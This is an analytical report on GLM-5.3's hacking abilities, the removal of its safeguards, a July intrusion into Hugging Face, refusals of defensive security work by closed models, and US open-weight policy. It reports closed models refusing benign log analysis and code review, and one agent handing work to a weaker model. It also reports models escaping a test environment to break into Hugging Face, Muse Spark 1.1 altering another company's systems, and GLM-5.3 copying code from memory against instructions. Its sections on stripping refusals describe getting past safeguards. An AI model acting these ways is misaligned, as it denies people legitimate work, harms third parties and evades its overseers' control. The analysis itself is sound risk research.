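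The first official assessment of GLM-5.3 came on 17 September from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI had earlier tested Kimi K3 with ExploitBench, counting the tasks in which the model reached each milestone on the way to a full exploit. It found K3 better than GLM-5.2, so the lead among open models had passed from GLM-5.2 to K3 and then to GLM-5.3 in one summer.

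On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the details of the tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

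These percentages are much lower than the 54.4% that Z.ai reported, probably because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while the benchmark's own score also counts partial progress. They also show how fast open models had improved. In Anthropic's earlier published results, Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws at least once, sometimes with hints, and the only other model to fully exploit any did so for two.

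Anthropic also tested the models on 100 random tasks from an internal benchmark based on flaws in open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Neither GLM-5.2, the previous GLM model, nor Claude Opus 4.6 did so in any attempt.

Finally, Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 to a security expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer. Epoch AI got a similar result with Firefox, according to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

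In October the security research firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, moving between machines in simulated networks. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar assessment.

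| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reported by Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits, tested by Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Taking control of open-source programs, tested by Anthropic | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6: none |
| Multi-stage attacks, tested by Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

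GLM-5.3 was much closer to the closed models at writing exploits than at carrying out long attacks. Breaking into a company takes both skills, so a criminal has to supply whichever one the model lacks.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also caught the model cheating in separate tests, where it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. This casts some doubt on any benchmark built from published flaws, since a model may remember published solutions. Memory cannot explain the browser results, though, because nobody had published those flaws.

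Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and evidence that open weights are dangerous supports its decision to sell access to its models while keeping the weights private. That interest matters more for its comparison of safeguards than for its findings about GLM-5.3's abilities, with which the other testers broadly agree. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor.

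### Safeguards that users can remove

In simulated tests, Anthropic tried three simple methods of getting around GLM-5.3's refusals, which worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. None worked against Claude models with safeguards on.

The comparison with Claude is uneven because the technique that always worked requires a copy of the weights, so no outsider could try it on Claude. The simulation also ran no code, so it measured whether the model was willing to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded. Still, the failures are consistent with Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

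Anthropic's team permanently removed the refusals from a copy of GLM-5.3 on its first attempt, using about $4,400 of computing. On two standard tests of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to 3% or less, with almost no loss of ability. Other developers had posted similar copies within days of the release, so a criminal would not have to spend the $4,400. Some companies now sell API access to modified open models, as Lambert and Florian Brand discuss in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026).

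Better refusals would have made little difference. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) said that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open models.

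Z.ai cannot recall the weights once they are published, which is why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk from publishing models with strong cyber capabilities "persistent and irreversible".

### How many months defenders get

The lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available without a developer monitoring its use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag in summer 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out.

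AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no defenders or alarms.

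So the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the big jump Mythos Preview made in April. A little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 largely matched it at writing exploits.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates a larger gap than CAISI's four months. The difference may be partly due to the tests. Some older hacking benchmarks had become too easy to separate the best models, and Epoch AI found that newer ones such as ExploitBench showed large gaps between models that had looked similar. The closed models had also improved between August and October. By Epoch AI's figures, open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, where the average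 lag is four months.

Attackers also care about price. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On the tasks DeepSeek V4-Pro shared with Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus cost $12.50. An attacker can use the savings to make many more attempts, so a slightly weaker model may be just as useful when failed attempts do the attacker no harm.

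### The marginal risk of GLM-5.3

The fact that a model can write exploits does not settle whether publishing it was a mistake. Marginal risk depends on what the release changed, which takes five steps to work out:

1. Threat: who might use the model, and for what?
2. Existing risk: what could those people already do without it?
3. Existing defences: what would stop them?
4. Added harm: how much more damage can they do with it?
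5. Cost of defending: what would it take to cope, and who would pay?

**Threat.** A likely misuse of GLM-5.3 is attacking organisations that are slow to update their software. Published fixes also give attackers clues to the flaws they repair. Anthropic spent $20.40 using GLM-5.3 to build an exploit for one publicly known flaw. If others cost about the same, a criminal group could produce a hundred for roughly $2,000 and look for companies that had not updated. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a broader danger, in which criminals run teams of hacking agents on private machines and only check on them occasionally.

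Criminals already had capable models before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. In August, still before the release, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Saxe (2026) points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that skilled human teams can already break into almost any organisation.

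Lambert notes that most known AI-assisted attacks on the public record are attributed to closed models. However, the record is bound to lean that way, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see misuse on their own services and publish reports about it, while nobody publishes such reports about models that criminals run in their own data centres.

A browser that updates itself may be safe within days of a fix, and large companies have staff who watch for intruders. Small businesses and volunteer projects have much weaker defences, and Glasswing helped them less.

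**Added harm.** Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases malicious people's hacking ability. Lambert answered on 6 October that the weights had been public for over a month and there was little evidence that much had changed. No one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden leap in risk.

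Researchers then disclosed a run of critical flaws during a month that some people called "Black October". These included one known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, where companies keep their code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. No public evidence ties GLM-5.3 to these events. Better tools for defenders would also lead to more disclosures.

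On 30 October Lambert largely stood by what he had written, but he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit the web page.

Lambert is right that the worst predictions have not come true. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", while Anthropic said only that the consequences "could be severe". But one quiet month is weak evidence, because intruders may stay hidden for a long time and investigators often can't tell which model they used. Lambert himself expects a proper answer to take years.

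Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models declined to help. Saxe argues that defenders have the advantage because they are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Lawfare argues that dangerous models can't be kept away from bad actors, and that governments should focus on improving security instead.

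Better security is necessary whatever Z.ai does, but delay still helps. A model can find a flaw in hours, while a volunteer may need weeks to write a fix and a hospital may need months to install it. Every extra month before attackers get a comparable model lets some volunteers and hospitals catch up. Z.ai bears little of the burden of rushed repairs, which falls on maintainers and on security teams that were already strained in October.

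Anthropic said the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from an open model. GLM-5.3 added more risk than that jailbreak, because no earlier open model had come so close to Mythos Preview. The release probably made attacks cheaper and more frequent, but there is no sign so far of the catastrophe some people expected. The next developer can also now argue that releasing a similar model adds no new risk. OpenAI's researchers had warned about this kind of gradual escalation when they tested gpt-oss.

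### What a developer can do before releasing weights

AISI divides methods for managing the risk of open-weight models into training, safeguards, auditing and access. A developer has to do most of this work before publishing the weights.

The earliest way to reduce risk is to filter hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, or to leave out training on hacking exercises. This lasts better than training the model to refuse, because the model lacks some of the skill and an attacker has to add it, not just get past a refusal. It works less well for hacking than it might for rare laboratory procedures. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same understanding of code as finding one to exploit it, so removing that understanding would make the model worse at its main task.

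It is unclear how much filtering would have reduced GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. Z.ai deliberately trained the model on security tasks, yet the title of its announcement called the abilities "emergent", meaning they appeared without specific training. If they came from the security training, Z.ai could have avoided most of the danger by leaving that training out, but if they came from general coding skill, any strong open coding model will carry some of the same risk.

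Training a model to refuse is cheap and will deter some casual misuse, but it can't be the main protection because Anthropic's team undid it at little cost. A developer should therefore judge a release by what the model can do without its refusals.

That requires attacking the model before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A smaller company could at least remove the refusals for about $4,400, as Anthropic's team did, and run the hacking tests again. Even a thorough test may miss some of the model's abilities, since better harnesses will appear after the release. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

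Outside auditors can catch problems that the developer misses or prefers to ignore, but only if they get access in time. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its findings on GLM-5.3 also came about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, and Anthropic's came after a month. The same tests, run in early August, could have informed Z.ai's decision. A Chinese company may not want to give an American agency early access to its best model, but the universities and security firms that helped Z.ai could have tested modified copies and published the results.

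A staged release can work well if the early period gives people enough time to fix the flaws that the model finds. A developer might, for example, wait until maintainers have repaired most of the serious ones. Chinese developers usually wait about two weeks anyway, which also gives them time to sell the model without competition.

These steps protect people only if a bad result can stop the release. Z.ai announced the length of its delay before it had finished testing, which suggests it had already decided to publish. A developer that takes the risk seriously would say beforehand which results would make it withhold the weights. It could still sell access through an API, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and publish a weaker model for people who need their own copy.

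## The Hugging Face intrusion: when closed models refused to help defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Closed models refused to analyse much of the evidence, so Hugging Face's security team used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. This defensive work is GLM-5.2's best-known success.

### The investigation

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion began on 11 July and Hugging Face shut the intruder out two days later. The company had noticed it through a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out serious warnings from routine alerts. To work out what the intruder had done, the security team then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

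The team first sent this material to frontier models through commercial APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log was full of real attack commands and code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Brookings quotes a later post in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they had refused much of the work because their safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

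The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The team needed no one's permission because the model has an MIT licence, as Willison notes. Agents built on GLM-5.2 went through the whole log, reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The log data, including references to stolen credentials, stayed on the company's systems during the analysis.

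The intruder had reached some internal datasets and gained administrator control over parts of the company's systems, including the ability to change its private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

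The estimate of hours instead of days comes from Hugging Face itself, and nobody has published a comparison with a closed model whose safeguards were off. The case therefore shows that GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job but doesn't show that it was better than Claude.

In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that responders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged". Delangue's business depends on open models. The company was more measured in its report. It called the experience "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models and advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

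That advice is harder for a small company to follow. One reader commenting on the report asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for people without a large server. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2. The company would still have to buy the machines and learn to use them before an incident.

### Ng's review of OpenWorker

AI researcher Andrew Ng had similar trouble, though he was not under attack. He and a colleague had released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that writes documents, sends Slack messages and updates calendars. Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes what happened when the team asked two closed coding agents to check its code for security flaws.

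Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did a decent job of listing ways an attacker might get in, then refused to go further. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team then completed the review using OpenWorker itself as the harness, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as the models. Ng does not report what the open models found, or whether the weaker Claude model could have done the work.

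Ng cannot think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could download it and send Claude the same request, and nothing in the text would distinguish the attacker's request from Ng's. However, the attacker could also send the request to Kimi K3, and then Claude's refusal would only have inconvenienced Ng.

### Why a filter refuses defenders

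When Fable 5 came out in June, Dianne Penn of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's safeguards were deliberately conservative and might block legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI had also warned that its filters might affect security professionals while it adjusted them.

Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

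- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which they should also block, although security professionals do it every day.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, which they often allow but still block a large fraction of the time.
- **Benign use**, such as log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart, which they should allow.

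By this standard, Fable was wrong to refuse to analyze Hugging Face's logs. Ng's request was less clear, because nobody knows before a scan whether it will reveal ordinary flaws or ones that only the best models can find.

A classifier has to judge a request mainly by its text, and the record of an attack contains the same commands as the attack. The developer can set it to block only requests that look very dangerous, or anything slightly suspicious. The stricter setting blocks more attackers but also more defenders. Anthropic chose a stricter setting for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

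Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests a month, 99,000 from defenders and 1,000 from attackers. A lenient filter blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the defenders'. A strict one blocks 99% of the attackers' and 20% of the defenders'. These rates are invented, but stricter filters generally block more requests from both groups.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
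| Attackers' requests answered | 100 | 10 |
| Defenders' requests refused | 1,980 | 19,800 |
| Share of all refusals that affect defenders | 69% | 95% |

The strict filter stops 90 more harmful requests and refuses 17,820 more harmless ones, or 198 for each harmful one it stops. That could be worthwhile if one answer might help someone shut down a hospital, but it would do far more harm than good if the answer only explained a well-known flaw. Under either setting, most refusals affect defenders because they far outnumber attackers.

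Refusals disrupt long investigations the most. Sending 17,000 events in batches of 100 would have taken Hugging Face 170 requests. Even if the filter had only a 2% chance of refusing each one, the chance of all of them getting through would have been 0.98^170, or about 3%. Batches full of attack commands also look far more suspicious than the average security request.

A strict filter's benefit depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If all 90 extra attackers could get the same answer from GLM-5.2, the filter would prevent no harm. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this point after the intrusion, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". His argument is convincing for log analysis, but it does not cover abilities that only the closed models have.

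Developers can reduce both kinds of error by building a better classifier. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology safeguards, which now let through many more harmless requests. But no classifier can distinguish between two people who send the same text for different reasons, so the developer has to know who is asking.

### Verified access for defenders

The closed labs' main answer is to check defenders' identities and then relax the filters for them. OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April that OpenAI was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, but in July it covered only Opus and Sonnet models,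 not Fable or Mythos.

Both companies have since expanded their programmes. OpenAI's now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI launched them in August with a new model for approved users. Anthropic's programme has had three levels since October. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

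| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 users; two-week target, now often longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 users; reviewed with the US government |
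| OpenAI: Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Organisations and individuals | Ordinary safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Red | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Organisations | The strongest cyber model needs separate approval |

All three of Anthropic's levels include Mythos, so a volunteer who maintains an open-source project can now apply to use it. The volunteer has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Red Team applicants also need background checks and company-controlled devices. At OpenAI, the same volunteer could get only Blue, which does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

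Hugging Face's investigation would fall under Anthropic's Defense level or OpenAI's Blue. But the intruder was inside for about two days, and Anthropic aims to decide on an application in about the same time. A company that applied on discovering an attack might get its answer after the attack was over. It has to apply in advance, just as it would have to set up an open model beforehand.

Verification also does not keep data in house. Anthropic still retains members' data unless they already have an exemption, and OpenAI's approval does not include one either. For now, a company in Hugging Face's position would usually have to let an outside provider keep a log that refers to stolen credentials.

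By default, both programmes are for internal use only, so members cannot pass their access on to customers. Both allow some work on other people's systems. Anthropic's covers independent bug bounty research, and OpenAI's covers systems that a member has explicit permission to test or analyse. OpenAI refers members who want to use Daybreak in services for customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires a second approval for firms that investigate break-ins for clients. These restrictions affect small businesses because they are more likely to hire an outside specialist than to employ one.

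Both companies acknowledge that their models still refuse some requests from approved users. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reported in July that verified researchers could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next for the same request. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained why refusals are a problem even when researchers ask for an attack. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, and it is almost impossible to know without trying to exploit it. Researchers then repeat the attack to check that the fix works.

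Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people direct a model freely. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. A product like Claude Security suits a code review such as Ng's, if the customer has an Enterprise plan, but is less suited to an investigation, where each answer raises new, unplanned questions.

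Some professionals are no longer waiting for the labs to fix the problem of refusals. David Bianco of Cisco's security group Talos calls the cost of refusals during an attack a "safety penalty" in *The safety penalty* (2026). TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies now build products around several models, including open ones they host themselves. Crowdfense's technical director, Paolo Stagno, told InternetUA that the company uses closed models mostly to take software apart and searches for flaws on local systems, because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and must not leak.

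### What the incident says about open weights

In this case the attackers were closed models, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open model helped instead. Ng argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that models should still refuse clearly criminal requests, but that safety efforts should otherwise focus on responsible use, because nobody can make a hammer safe by changing how it is built.

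Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, agrees that open models filled a gap the American labs had left, but he also expects open models to be capable of a similar intrusion before long. OpenAI had reduced refusals in the models behind the intrusion and turned off the usual filters to measure their full hacking ability, and anyone can do much the same to a downloaded model.

The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models in hacking. At that rate, an open model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. Open models may take longer to become capable of a similar intrusion, because GLM-5.3 was still weak at long attacks in October and the July intrusion also involved a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model.

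Keeping the weights closed did not prevent the intrusion, because OpenAI had turned off the safeguards itself. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) notes that OpenAI had loosened the same kind of safeguard that later blocked Hugging Face. But OpenAI's control of the models helped afterwards. The company could identify its models as the source of the intrusion, deactivate the unreleased one and work with Hugging Face on the investigation. It also found that the models had used accounts on four other services. If a stranger had run downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

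Ng's argument is strongest for models like GLM-5.2. Hugging Face needed a model to read attack records quickly, which didn't require the ability to carry out the attack. The incident is good evidence for publishing a model as capable as GLM-5.2, but much weaker evidence for publishing one that can hack as well as the intruder.

Delangue wants defenders to have the same capabilities as attackers. His argument applies better to code reviews like Ng's, because finding a flaw before an attacker does may require a model as good as the attacker's. Verified access can give defenders such a model without giving it to attackers, if the labs approve the right people and the filters don't block their work. Hugging Face now has both its own copy of GLM-5.2 and a place in OpenAI's programme.

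## Government decisions on open weights in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

In July 2026, senior American officials debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, one of which Hugging Face was then using to investigate a break-in. They backed away from the idea, and in August they left open-weight models out of a new programme for testing AI before release. China has drafted export rules that are less strict for open releases than for other transfers. The European Union exempts open-source models from some duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

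### The measures Washington considered

The White House sounded firmly in favour of open weights in August 2025. Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested that month that the government opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Other officials were already drafting restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that colleagues who wanted to protect innovation blocked all of these proposals.

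Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the proposed restrictions. By then, some of the people who had blocked them had left the White House. A week later Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions were "on the table", as Uren reports. Citing the New York Times, The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* describes weeks of debate between Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

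The table lists the main options from 2025 and 2026. The government published no drafts, so the last column gives likely effects.

| Option | What it would do | Likely effect on an American business with its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a trade blacklist | Require a licence to supply the Chinese developer | Could keep using the model |
| Sanctions | Bar most dealings with the developer | Could keep the files, but not buy support or API access |
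| Cloud ban | Stop US cloud companies doing business with the developer | Little, unless it rents its computers |
| Liability order | Allow hosting only by companies that guarantee security and pay for breaches | Might have to accept the liability or stop |
| Security advisory | Warn companies about Chinese developers | No legal effect |
| Federal purchasing rules | Limit which models government agencies use | Could lose government customers |

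The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a company. This makes it weaker against published weights than Axios suggests when it writes that the list would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu. Z.ai went on publishing models, and Hugging Face ran one of them on its own machines.

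A cloud ban would probably hurt Kimi K3 more than GLM-5.2, because large hosts need Moonshot's agreement to offer K3 but can offer GLM-5.2 without contacting Z.ai.

Officials could also discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. A source told Axios that the real process was "slower and more durable" than a ban and consisted of purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use the models.

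### Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the opposition to restrictions. On 24 July, he shared an open letter published by Microsoft in his first post on X. "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models," he wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). More than 200 organisations eventually signed the letter, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and OpenClaw. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

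The letter accepts that nobody can take back published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that closed models are also dangerous, because a few of them become single points of failure that outsiders cannot examine. It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions, help startups and researchers get computing power, and base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

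Three days after Huang's post, Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful models, and such a state could train one in secret and give it only to its army. Stopping American businesses from using Kimi would not prevent that, nor would it stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses. Amodei instead wants to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

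Huang and Amodei agree about a ban but disagree about what should happen before a release. The letter assumes that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, because a software maintainer can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days. As Amodei says, it supports testing models rather than keeping all weights closed.

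Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, which seems to conflict with Amodei's statement and with OpenAI's signature on the letter. The accounts are compatible if the labs wanted action against distillation, since sanctions for it would fall on the same Chinese companies. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, went further and said the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

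After the outcry, the administration backed down, at least temporarily, and turned to making American open models more competitive. Industry officials had not expected harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned visit in September, so diplomacy as well as lobbying may have influenced the decision.

### The testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order in early June that called for a voluntary system of testing before release. On 4 August officials previewed the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended the preview or received briefings.

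According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Developers give the government access for a 30-day review before release. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The tests concern hacking ability, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

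The framework does not cover open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The White House has not publicly explained why, but observers have suggested three reasons.

A review before release can be useful even if users can later strip out a model's safeguards, because reviewers can remove the refusals themselves and measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A review that tested only refusals would be of little use. The period before release also matters more for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

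Another consideration is industrial policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told an interviewer that the administration was "extremely interested" in building American open-source AI for worldwide use. A month's delay would matter little to Meta, which took 66 days to publish Muse Spark Open, but a small startup might struggle to provide a secure facility and staff for a government review.

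The last explanation is that a voluntary scheme relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have much less reason to seek. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This explains why the framework could not cover Chinese models well, but not why it leaves out Meta's.

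### Who carries the burden

Critics complain that only closed developers have to wait. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four months on average, so a 30-day review could use up a quarter of a closed model's lead. The loss would be smaller if rivals needed the released model to catch up, for instance by distilling it, because the review would delay them too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

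Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University supports open weights but wants them reviewed. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was already planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy argues convincingly that deciding to publish a model's weights should not excuse a company from the tests a closed version would face.

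The exemption also has a drawback for open developers. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they were largely left out of the preview, so the big closed labs have seen rules that smaller companies have not. If the government later extends those rules, the smaller companies, which have fewer lawyers, will also have had less time to prepare.

Early reports suggested that the White House might extend its AI review to open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the day after the preview that officials were considering adding them, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that exempt models might face review after a jump in capability. On 13 August, the day before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include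 powerful open models.

The government has announced no such change since, so the exemption appears to stand, but outsiders cannot check the current text. In early November the government refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

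A permanent regulator is also under discussion. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha, Bessent has proposed an independent body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. Sacks opposes any such agency. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts that developers would have to wait for approval of their models, as drivers do at a licensing office, while China would face no such delay.

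### What a restriction can do once weights are public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places where a few companies control something many people need. Chips are one chokepoint, and the developer's decision to publish is another. After publication, the best remaining chokepoints are the sites that distribute weights and the companies that rent out computers.

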